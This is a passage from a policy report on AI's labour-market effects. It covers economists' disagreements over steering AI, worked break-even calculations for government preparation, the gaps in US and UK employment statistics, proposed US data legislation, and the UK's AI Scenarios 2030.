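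Cochrane gives his reasons in *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Economists normally expect anyone who proposes a regulation to identify a market failure, show that the regulation would correct it, and consider how the regulation could go wrong. Cochrane thinks the signatories have done none of this. They warn of displacement, but he argues that workers found other work after earlier inventions. Mechanised looms reduced the wages of skilled weavers in Britain, but they made cloth cheap and created many more jobs in factories. He sees no comparable shock in today's employment or productivity figures, and thinks governments can react if one appears, as they did with aviation safety.

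Cochrane also expects steering to serve whoever has political influence. Taxi firms tried to stop Uber, he says, and governments may now obstruct Waymo's driverless cars to protect Uber's drivers. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres, so they have good reason to want rules that keep out competitors, which makes him suspicious of their executives' signatures. Vague fears held back nuclear power, and genetically modified food in Europe, for a generation. If companies had to submit a model to the government before releasing it, he expects officials would censor its answers.

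Smith adds that nobody knows how to steer in the right direction. When James Watt was developing his steam engine in 1765, he could not have foreseen most of its uses, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. AI experts have also misjudged their technology's effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Demand for radiologists rose instead. Smith argues that a panel choosing which kinds of AI to encourage would be handing out rewards and punishments almost at random. He supports action on AI's security risks but thinks that doing nothing may be the best economic policy.

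Acemoglu replies that AI already has a direction, because AI companies are trying to build AGI. In comments quoted by Axios, he describes this as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work "in all but name". On this view, a government that does nothing accepts the companies' choice. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that inaction is neutral, but it does not answer Smith, because a government can dislike the present direction without knowing which alternative would be better for workers.

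DeLong draws a different lesson from the weavers. The need for labour in hand-made textiles collapsed over about 75 years, from 1775 to 1850, and he worries about a rapid modern equivalent. The new factory jobs that Cochrane mentions are little comfort to someone whose trade disappears in five years. Workers as a group have eventually found other work after every past invention, but a government can infer little from this about how many people will need help in the meantime.

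The nuclear example can also support the case for preparation. Winter and Bullock agree that governments overregulated nuclear power, but they argue that an unprepared government is likely to regulate badly once voters demand action, harming the industry without helping the public. If they are right, anyone who fears clumsy intervention should want the government to employ people who understand AI. Cochrane could reply that a larger staff would look for things to regulate. The outcome would probably depend on the staff's powers, since officials who can only publish hiring figures cannot block a product.

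### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, offer a different reason not to rush. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compared AI to electricity and predicted that AI's economic effects would be profound but take decades to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, electricity made little difference to factory owners until they had reorganised their buildings and working methods. Even after a sudden leap at the first stage, the other three would still have to follow. In their *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore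 say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

They also argue that people with access to AI don't necessarily use it. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and use has grown since.

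The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this account of adoption in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that employees often adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Hospitals bought older prediction software after long meetings and paid specialists to install it, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot during an appointment. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differed, so both figures may be accurate, but the gap makes it hard to say how far AI has spread even within one profession.

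For employment, the slower stages probably matter more. A doctor who consults a chatbot does not change how many doctors a hospital employs. The hospital would first have to reorganise its work, and regulators might have to agree. So far, capabilities have improved rapidly with no clear rise in overall unemployment, which fits this account, though most of the evidence concerns weaker models than those of late 2026. Some effects need little reorganisation, however. A firm can stop hiring juniors as soon as its managers believe the experienced staff can cope without them.

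The deeper disagreement is over whether AI will start to improve itself. The AI Futures Project expected a self-reinforcing cycle of AI research within two to ten years, producing systems that could overcome many obstacles to their own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to such a cycle, and that better technical design would not remove obstacles outside the technology anyway. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock reported that, according to engineers at some leading laboratories, AI was writing a significant majority of the code for its successors. This falls short of a self-sustaining cycle, but it is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that researchers were nowhere close than with their claim about outside obstacles. They acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

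Slow adoption of AI would give governments time to prepare, but they would still have to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Whatever keeps an agency from adopting new tools for decades may also keep it from fixing its benefit system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they blame weak state capacity in the United States for the lack of investment in resilience, by which they mean the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it.

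They wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but considers AI's dangers abnormal (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can launch a cyberattack without reorganising a company. They still want governments to avoid what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An emergency order against releasing a model could do all three, but governments can survey employers every month without doing any of them.

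### When preparation pays

A simple calculation shows where these positions differ. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avoid if a shock came, and p the probability of the shock. On average, preparing is worth its cost if p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L.

Suppose the invented country with 30 million workers can spend £250 million on better data and a more adaptable benefit system. In a severe shock, 500,000 people would lose their jobs, and each would lose £10,000 less if help came promptly rather than late. The avoidable loss, L, is then £5 billion, and C/L is 5%. The government should prepare if it thinks the probability of the shock is above 5%.

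L is only the loss that preparation prevents, which may be much less than the total damage. If the government has a 41% chance of getting all four stages of its response right, as in the earlier example, the expected saving falls to about £2 billion and the break-even probability rises to 12%.

Slow adoption also reduces L, because a late response would still arrive in time to help many people. Suppose the yearly loss climbs steadily to the same peak over 20 years instead of five, and help arrives five years after the first sign in either case. People would lose a quarter as much while they waited, so L falls from £5 billion to £1.25 billion and the break-even probability rises from 5% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore makes preparation less urgent, but preparing could still be worthwhile.

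Cochrane's objection requires another term. Suppose preparation also leads ministers to adopt a policy, such as a restriction on automation, that costs the economy an amount M if no shock comes. Preparing now pays if

p × L > C + (1 − p) × M,

which means that p must be greater than (C + M)/(L + M). If M is £4 billion, or 0.2% of annual output in a £2 trillion economy, the break-even probability jumps from 5% to 47%. If there is only a one-in-four chance that ministers make this mistake, it is about 21%. The threshold would be higher still if the policy also did harm during a shock.

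In this example, the possible cost of a mistake matters far more than the cost of preparing. If there were no mistaken policy, doubling C to £500 million would raise the threshold only from 5% to 10%. Cochrane's argument is therefore strong against measures that could lead to large mistakes, but much weaker against other measures.

Winter and Bullock go to the opposite extreme and treat L as almost limitless. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% chance of some benefit would justify its cost "a thousand times over". That would require a benefit 20,000 times the cost. For a measure costing £250 million, the benefit would have to be £5 trillion, or two and a half years of the invented country's output. At the same odds, a measure that saved £5 billion would only break even. Transformative AI could involve sums as large as £5 trillion, but one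 data programme or benefit system would usually affect only a small part of them.

Preparing in stages can make financial sense at a lower probability of a shock than committing all the money at once. Suppose a government spends £50 million on data now and the other £200 million only if the data show a shock beginning. Because it starts the second stage later, it avoids £3 billion of losses instead of £5 billion. If p is the probability of a shock, the plan is worth its cost when p × £3 billion is greater than £50 million + p × £200 million, which means p must be above about 1.8%. The full £250 million programme needed 5%. This calculation assumes that the data are reliable enough to detect the shock without false alarms.

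Nobody can measure p for transformative AI, and reasonable estimates differ widely. The calculation still helps governments choose between policies, because it shows which ones make sense even to someone who thinks a shock is unlikely.

### Measures that are useful in any scenario

Some preparations are worth having even if AI turns out to have modest effects. Monthly hiring data would also help officials respond to a recession, and a benefit system that staff can quickly adapt would have helped during the pandemic. If these ordinary uses are worth £150 million to the invented country, they cover all but £100 million of the £250 million cost, and the break-even probability drops from 5% to 2%. If they are worth £250 million or more, the programme covers its cost even if the shock never comes.

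| Measure | If AI's effects are small or slow | If AI displaces many people quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly data on hiring by occupation | Helps with recessions and ordinary job changes | Shows who needs help and where |
| A benefit system that staff can adapt | Helps in other emergencies | Gets money to people sooner |
| An automatic trigger | Costs little, unless a recession sets it off | Avoids a long political delay |
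| Retraining for occupations chosen in advance | Mostly wasted | Helps if officials chose correctly |
| Restrictions on automation | Slow down useful technology | May protect some jobs, at a cost to output |

Xavier recommends a similar test for public bodies' own use of AI. Their rules should work whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates, and officials should review them every three to six months. Specified incidents or new capabilities would automatically trigger stricter controls. This is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma, but it depends on choosing the right indicator. A trigger based on the unemployment rate would have missed the fall in junior hiring described earlier.

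In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee (2026) proposes a compromise along these lines. McAfee has worked with Brynjolfsson on technology and the economy for 15 years, but he declined to sign because he objected to steering. He published an edited statement that instead calls for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to AI's challenges. One reader replied that a promise to respond quickly was worth little, because Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in more than a decade. An automatic trigger would partly meet this objection, though Congress would first have to pass it.

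Narayanan and Kapoor also favour several measures that do not depend on fast progress. Narayanan's slides recommend investing in things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as workforce training, knowledge of how to use AI, and open data. In their newsletter, they argue that researchers need to get much better at measuring the present, because people who disagree about how fast AI is spreading today cannot settle arguments about the future.

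Cochrane even doubts that more research is needed. In the Cato Institute podcast, he says that economists are already producing an enormous number of papers on AI, and that he sees no market failure holding them back. He thinks economists are bad at predicting the effects of completely new technologies, and cites their attempts to estimate the cost of climate change a century ahead. This is a fair criticism of long-range forecasts, but it is much less persuasive against collecting data on what is happening now. His own advice is to react to problems in real time, which officials cannot do if they learn about a fall in junior hiring two years late.

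## Can governments see AI's effects as they happen?

Governments usually learn about large changes in national employment within weeks. They are much slower to notice changes affecting a small group, such as young programmers, and they have almost no official data connecting a firm's use of AI to its workers' jobs. American lawmakers and researchers have proposed several remedies, but some depend on employers reporting things they cannot know.

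### Where official labour statistics come from

Statistical agencies survey households and employers and draw on administrative data. The main American household survey is the Current Population Survey, which covers roughly 60,000 households a month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses it to calculate the unemployment rate. People count as unemployed if they have no job and have looked for one in the past month, so the rate leaves out a graduate who has given up looking.

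The survey records age and occupation but has no questions about AI. Researchers therefore sort workers by their occupation's estimated exposure to it. Many of those estimates rely on O*NET, a government database describing the tasks in more than 900 occupations. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that O*NET has an average of only 71 observations per occupation and that some of its data date from 2006.

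Employers know more than households about pay and hiring. The monthly payroll survey measures jobs and hourly pay by industry, but not by age or occupation. Since 2023 the Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which comes out every two weeks. The results depend heavily on the wording. In November 2025 the bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods and services to whether they used it in any business function. The share using AI rose from 10% to 17% (Goldschlag 2026, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*).

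The bureau's Annual Business Survey is more detailed, but its results are about two years old when published. The 2023 edition covered AI use from 2020 to 2022 and came out in autumn 2024, so its figures almost entirely predated ChatGPT.

The most complete administrative data are wage records. Nearly all American employers report each worker's pay to a state agency every quarter, as part of the unemployment insurance system. The Census Bureau links these records to age and other personal details, which lets researchers follow someone from one employer to the next. But most states do not ask for the worker's occupation, information that officials in the invented case also lacked.

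Beech and Goldschlag describe these delays and gaps:

| Source | Delay | Best use | Main gap for studying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Weeks | Unemployment by age or broad occupation | Small groups; use of AI |
| Payroll survey | Weeks | Jobs and pay by industry | Age and occupation |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Under a month | Share of firms using AI | Effects on individual workers |
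| Annual Business Survey | About two years | How firms use AI | AI questions only in some years |
| Occupational employment survey | Several months, once a year | Jobs and wages in detailed occupations | Changes within the year |
| Linked wage records | 4–6 months | Workers' moves between employers | Occupation |
| Unemployment insurance claims | About a week | Sudden layoffs | People who do not qualify or apply |
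| Tax records | 1–2 years | Contractors' incomes | Anything recent |

Weekly unemployment insurance claims, which look like the best early warning, would miss school leavers who never get a first office job, because people without a recent job generally don't qualify for the insurance.

The Census Bureau holds both the surveys of AI adoption and the linked wage records, but Beech reports that the bureau has not connected them. Officials can estimate how many insurers use AI and how many young people insurers employ, but they cannot tell whether the insurers that adopted AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners.

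### How large must a change be before a survey detects it?

Every survey result contains some error because the agency interviews only a sample of people. If a proportion p of a random sample of n people are unemployed, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

About 95% of the time, the true figure lies within 1.96 standard errors of the result.

Suppose a monthly survey covers 60,000 people in the labour force, of whom 4% are unemployed. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 60,000), or 0.08 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.84% and 4.16%. The standard error of the change between two separate monthly samples is √2 times as large, so the rate would have to move by about 0.22 points before statisticians could be reasonably confident that the change was real. In the invented country, the 35,000 missing junior jobs would raise unemployment by only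 about 0.12 points.

The same survey is far less precise for small groups. Suppose one worker in every thousand is a programmer aged 22 to 25, so the sample contains 60 of them. If three are unemployed, the rate is 5% and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 60), or 2.8 points. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 10%. Unemployment in the group would have to rise by about 7.8 points, to nearly 13%, before a comparison of two months could distinguish the rise from chance. That threshold is rough because the formula works poorly when only three people in the sample are unemployed.

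A fall in the number of young programmers with jobs is equally hard to detect. If the sample contains 60 employed young programmers in one month, that count has a standard error of about √60, or 7.7 people. The difference between two months has a standard error of about 11 people, so the count would have to fall by 21 or 22 people (36%) to be statistically significant. The November 2025 version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. In this survey, a fall of that size would reduce the count from 60 to about 50, which could easily be chance.

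A real fall of 36% would also go undetected about half the time, because sampling error would make the measured fall smaller than the threshold in many samples. The number of young programmers would have to fall by about half for the chance of detection to reach 80%.

By the same calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% fall, the agency would need 2 × (2.8 / 0.16)² people from the group in each period, or about 610, ten times as many as it has. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for statistical significance, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) Combining twelve months of data would provide 720 interviews, but many would be repeat interviews. The agency would also have to compare one full year with another, so it would wait a long time for an answer.

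Real surveys differ somewhat from this example. The Census Bureau interviews many of the same households in consecutive months, which makes estimates of monthly changes more precise, but it also samples neighbouring homes together, which makes them less precise. Neither practice changes the conclusion for such a small group. Goldschlag considers the Current Population Survey unsuitable for studying workers aged 22 to 25 in an occupation like programming.

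Private payroll data largely avoid this problem. The ADP sample contains at least 3.5 million workers. If one in a thousand were a young programmer, it would include 3,500 of them, and a fall of about 5% would be hard to explain by chance. But ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, and adding more of them would not remove the resulting bias.

### Falling response rates and political pressure

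American statistical agencies are trying to measure AI's effects while fewer people answer their surveys. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* describes response rates at the Bureau of Labor Statistics as plummeting. Only 10–15% of firms respond to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 firms at a time, so it still gets 20,000 to 30,000 responses, but it has to withhold about 28% of the survey's state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

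If half as many people respond to a survey, the standard error rises by 41%. Contacting more people can fix that, but not the bias that arises when those who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose 5% of people are unemployed, and 60% of people with jobs answer the survey but only 50% of those without. The survey would show unemployment of 4.2%, however many people the agency contacted. Statisticians give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this helps only if they know how the missing people differ.

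In summer 2025 President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists across the political spectrum warned that such interference could undermine confidence in the figures. In 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner. He told senators the public needs to know that science drives the agency's decisions.

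Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios that the loss of trust had a different cause, a large downward revision to job growth under President Biden that was published after the 2024 election. BLS publishes estimates quickly and later checks them against fuller records, so revisions are normal. In August 2026 it published preliminary revisions to March state employment that averaged 0.4%, according to Newsroom America. A revision of that size is 20,000 jobs in a state with five million.

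Distrust of official figures would matter a great deal if a government used them to trigger policies automatically. A president who did not want to pay for a hiring subsidy could pressure the official whose figures would start it. Opponents could dismiss the figures as political even if nobody had interfered.

BLS is moving its state figures on job openings, hires and separations from monthly to annual release, Newsroom America reported in September 2026. These estimates were never very detailed. The Foundation for American Innovation says 7,000–8,000 businesses complete the underlying survey each month, or about 150 per state. But a governor who wants to know whether hiring has collapsed will now have to wait longer or use other sources. The Census Bureau has been promoting its quarterly indicators, but these come from the linked wage records and arrive months later.

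The Federal Reserve is looking for faster data too, since it uses BLS figures to help set interest rates. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep up with the economy, and in summer 2026 he launched a task force to explore new data sources.

### The AI Workforce Hub

The US government's main plan for filling these gaps is the AI Workforce Research Hub. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Labor Department to create it with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The plan called for recurring analyses of AI's effects on workers and scenarios for a range of possible impacts.

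The Hub appears not to have launched. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said it would open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). He hoped it would become "the central source of truth" on AI and work. In July the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page still described it in the future tense, and in August, 13 months after the Action Plan, Beech listed it among the department's plans.

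Officials have also given the Labor Department's hub more than one purpose. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* describes a collection of resources that includes the department's guide to AI literacy. Teaching materials may be useful to workers, but they do not measure AI's effects.

The department has made more progress in recruiting companies. Its page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights. Sonderling told Axios that the department had signed memoranda of understanding with many technology companies, and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. He said that "the government does not have the data" but that large companies do. He promised to publish the findings.

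The partners hold different kinds of information. OpenAI can see what people ask its models to do, but not whether their employers have stopped hiring. The job site Indeed has job advertisements, which don't show who was hired. Workday and UKG, which sell software for managing staff and pay, are closer to the employment records that researchers need. Combining these sources would be most useful, because analysts could then compare staffing at firms that use AI heavily with staffing at similar firms that do not. The Hub's page does not specify what data each partner will provide, or whether anyone may link it to other data.

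ADP and Anthropic, whose data Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, are not on the list. Participating companies can presumably stop, and their customers may not represent the economy. The companies also have an interest in how the results look, and so does the administration, which doubts AI will cause widespread job losses. Sonderling expects more augmentation and new jobs, and he may be right, but outside researchers will need access to the data and methods to check.

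The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) sets out the design for the Hub that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed in December 2025. AI developers would share anonymous usage data, payroll and hiring companies would share data on jobs and pay, and federal agencies would add questions about AI to their surveys. A voluntary committee of independent economists would analyse the combined data, work out the causes of what companies observe, and publish regular reports and forecasts. The design still depends on companies choosing to take part.

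### What employers can truthfully report

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), would require employers to say when AI contributes to layoffs. It would extend the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs and plant closures. If AI were a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the notice would also have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list any efforts to retrain staff.

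The percentage is the weakest part of the proposal, because an honest employer may have no single correct answer. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people to answer customers' questions. A chatbot starts answering 40% of the questions, and the loss of a large client reduces the number of questions by 40%. The company now needs 360 people (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6), so it dismisses 640. AI's share of those losses depends on which cause the managers count first, and either order is valid. If they count the chatbot first, AI accounts for 400 of the 640 losses, or 63%. If they count the lost client first, AI accounts for 40% of the remaining 600 jobs, which is 240 losses, or 38%.

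Real cases are even harder, because managers may have bought the chatbot only after losing the client. Goldschlag warns that the longer firms use AI, the harder they will find it to isolate its effects, because they also reorganise work and buy other equipment. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, more than 95% of firms said that AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Some of those firms may not know whether AI affected their headcount.

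The PREPARE Act would accept employers' good-faith estimates, which protects them from punishment for guessing wrong but makes their answers hard to check. A company that wants to look innovative could exaggerate AI's role, while one that fears bad publicity could understate it. The number of job cuts that employers voluntarily attribute to AI already varies greatly from month to month.

Layoff notices would also miss the fall in junior hiring, because a firm that leaves 50 junior posts empty sends no notice. Beech adds that the existing law excludes remote workers, contractors and smaller employers, and that notices go to state and local governments but not to the federal government. Officials would need to combine the notices to produce national figures.

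Notices would be more reliable if each employer were asked to report how many people it dismissed, what their jobs were, and whether it had introduced AI for the same work in the past year. Employers know these facts, and analysts could compare many such notices without each employer having to explain the cause of the dismissals.

New York legislators have proposed requiring employers to report how they use AI and how it affects hiring. Kertai (2026), in *Getting AI’s Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, opposes new reporting requirements and prefers studies and expanded surveys. He points out that employees often start using public AI tools before their employer adopts any, so company reports may considerably understate AI use. This is a good reason to survey workers as well, but no affordable expansion of a household survey would reach enough young programmers to show a 16%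 fall within months.

#### Asking workers and AI companies

Workers can say whether they use AI, though some will not realise that their ordinary software contains it. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey: whether people used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Researchers could then compare the pay and hours of users and non-users instead of relying on estimates of exposure. The foundation also suggests a longer annual set of questions, including whether AI has changed the size of a worker's immediate team, though many workers would have to guess the answer.

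In 2027, BLS will begin interviewing a new group of young Americans for a survey that will follow them for decades, and it is already designing the questionnaire. If the questionnaire leaves out AI, researchers will have no record of how these people used AI at the start of their careers.

The PREPARE Act would require agencies to add or improve AI questions in five surveys within a year, require employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, and pilot a project to track moves between occupations. It would authorise $22 million over five years for consultation, up to 20 expert staff, prizes for ways to measure AI's abilities, and data sharing. It provides no extra money for the survey questions or the Hub, so agencies would have to take that money from other work. The bill had not become law by August 2026. A House committee has approved another bill, the AWARE Act, which would have BLS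 compile statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.

AI companies know more than employers about how people actually use their products. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would let these companies report the kinds of tasks people use AI for, broken down by place and age group. Federal agencies could not treat a company less favorably for declining. Even truthful reports would contain nothing about jobs lost or created. The bill also forbids companies to submit information about particular employers, so nobody could use the data to compare a firm that adopted AI with one that did not. The data would be at least three months old when the government received them.

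#### Adding occupation to wage records

The most useful change may be to add each worker's occupation, hours and place of work to the wage records that employers already file. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends this over nine senators' request that BLS collect occupations and wages through its job-openings survey. That survey has too few respondents, and the extra questions would burden them heavily. Employers know what jobs their staff do, and the wage records would not require them to guess why anyone left. If one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million American workers were a young programmer, complete records would cover about 160,000 young programmers, compared with 60 in the survey example.

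Employers would have to translate their job titles into standard occupation codes, which can be difficult. States also control what these records contain, so Congress would have to pass a requirement, pay for new systems, or persuade states to adopt a common standard. A growing number of states already collect extra details such as job titles. The national data would still arrive months late, because the records are quarterly and take time to process.

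Occupation records would not show which firms use AI. Beech, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, has so far described the problems without recommending specific changes. Based on her account, one option is for the Census Bureau to link firms' answers about AI to their workers' wage records. Researchers could then compare junior hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at similar firms, without asking employers to explain their hiring. They would still have to allow for the possibility that growing or struggling firms are more likely to adopt AI.

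### British data

Britain's payroll records are available sooner than those of the United States but have a similar gap, because they do not include occupation. Employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday, so the Office for National Statistics can publish monthly employee numbers within weeks and break them down by age and industry. The Labour Force Survey, Britain's main household survey, does record occupation, but so few people responded that the office suspended its estimates in October 2023 and later resumed them with warnings about quality.

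To measure AI use, the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and institutions in Germany and Australia surveyed about 6,000 senior executives across their four countries, according to Goldschlag. Executives know what their firms have bought and plan to buy, but they may not know what employees use on their own initiative. If British employers added occupation to their payroll reports, the AIEI could detect a fall in junior office hiring within a month or two.

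## Can governments analyse and plan for what may come next?

Good labour data can show how AI has already affected work. Officials use scenarios, economic models, risk registers and exercises to prepare for what it may do next. The UK government has published detailed scenarios for AI in 2030, two of which include unemployment at or above recession levels. But when members of parliament have asked departments how many jobs AI might eliminate, ministers have mostly pointed to monitoring, training schemes or another organisation's work.

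| Method | What officials get from it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Several contrasting accounts of the future | Nobody has to act on any of them |
| Economic models | Numbers, such as job losses per year | The numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has measured |
| Risk registers | Threats ranked by likelihood and damage | Distant or gradual changes drop off the list |
| Exercises | Evidence of how officials would respond | Officials rehearse a sudden event and then face a slow one |

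The methods work best together. In the invented country where firms stop hiring juniors, a scenario would describe how that might happen. Economists would use a model to estimate how many young people would lose out and how much it would cost to support them. Whoever keeps the risk register would make one department responsible, and an exercise would test whether that department could get money to a 19-year-old who had never had a job.

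### The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030*

The most detailed British attempt to look ahead is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with the AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office is headed by the government's chief scientific adviser. It wrote an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. By June 2026 it had rewritten them all because AI had changed so much.

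For the first set, the office drew on more than 70 experts to choose five factors that were important to AI's future and highly uncertain. It defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. It then discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

The 2026 edition has six factors: how capable AI becomes, who controls the best models and can use them, how secure AI is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and how well countries cooperate. Displacement used to be part of adoption, but the office separated them because firms can use AI widely without replacing people. The office scores each of the five scenarios from 1 to 5 on every factor. The scenarios therefore cover only a few of the 15,625 possible combinations (5⁶), though most of the others may make little sense.

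The scenarios follow three trajectories to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues at its current pace, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If it accelerates, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses stay within junior and routine roles |
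| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 3 | 3 | Exposed sectors lay off many people, who often take lower-paid work |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment is stable and wages grow |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment exceeds recession levels while the economy booms |

More capable AI does not always displace more workers in these scenarios. AI is less capable in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, but it displaces more workers because firms can automate work with cheap models that anyone can download. In Augmented Growth, people still check and direct most work, partly for legal and social reasons and partly because there is not enough computing power to automate everything.

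The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but opposite results for workers. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms start automating jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. The unemployed spend less, which cancels almost all the expected economic growth, and much of the profit goes overseas. To tell which of these futures was coming, a labour ministry would need to track how firms were using AI and whether they were still hiring, as well as what AI could do.

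The Government Office for Science gives few numbers for jobs in its Transformation Economy scenario. "Recession-era levels" of unemployment could mean about 8.5%, as in 2011, or almost 12%, as in 1984. In a British workforce of roughly 35 million, the difference is more than a million people. The scenario also does not specify how many people lose their jobs. If one million did, 500,000 would still need support; if three million did, 1.5 million would. An official would have to choose a figure before budgeting for the scenario.

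Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The office did not estimate likelihoods, and it assumed no new action by the UK government so that officials could add a policy and consider what would change. The office also names several weaknesses in the scenarios. They generally assume that firms will adopt AI more widely as it becomes more capable, although laws or public distrust could prevent this. They also focus more on job losses than on job quality, loneliness and education.

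In the two scenarios with the most displacement, sudden workforce changes begin in 2029, about three years after the office published the scenarios. The government in the earlier example needed five years to get help to people. Twelve departments took part in the scenario workshops, including the Treasury and the education department. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, is not listed among them.

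### From scenarios to decisions

Departments can use the scenarios for backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also stress-test an existing policy by examining how it would perform in each scenario. They can also add a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work.

A stress test of the government's AI training programme, which aims to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030, shows how useful such tests can be. The training would be valuable in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs involve overseeing AI or fitting it into a business. In Slow Burn it would help people do their existing jobs, but few new ones appear. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, new jobs depend mainly on manual skill, physical presence and human contact, so a course in using AI would be poor preparation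 for them. After this test, a department might keep the programme and also plan how to train office workers for jobs in social care.

It is hard to tell whether ministers use the scenarios this way. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken three weeks after the scenarios were published, the MP Justin Madders asked whether the business department favoured one of the five, and whether its approach to regulation would depend on which one it was aiming for. The minister Blair McDougall replied that he was focusing on innovation and investment, and did not name a scenario. He did not need to, since a stress test is meant to find policies that work in several futures, but he did not mention any such policies either.

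At the same hearing, another MP raised the warning in *AI Scenarios 2030* that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, said he took this seriously but called it "a pretty low-probability scenario". The Government Office for Science did not include likelihoods in the scenario exercise, so his estimate must have come from another source.

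The Department of Health and Social Care has gone further than most. It took the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them beyond 2030, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about what each would mean for patients, staff and equity. But the work focused mainly on how the health system might use AI. In July 2026, the department confirmed in a written answer to parliament, *Health Services* (2026), that it had not estimated the health costs of AI-related job losses and the stress they cause. Doctors would see the patients affected, even though employers and other ministries would make the decisions behind those losses.

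### Risk registers and exercises

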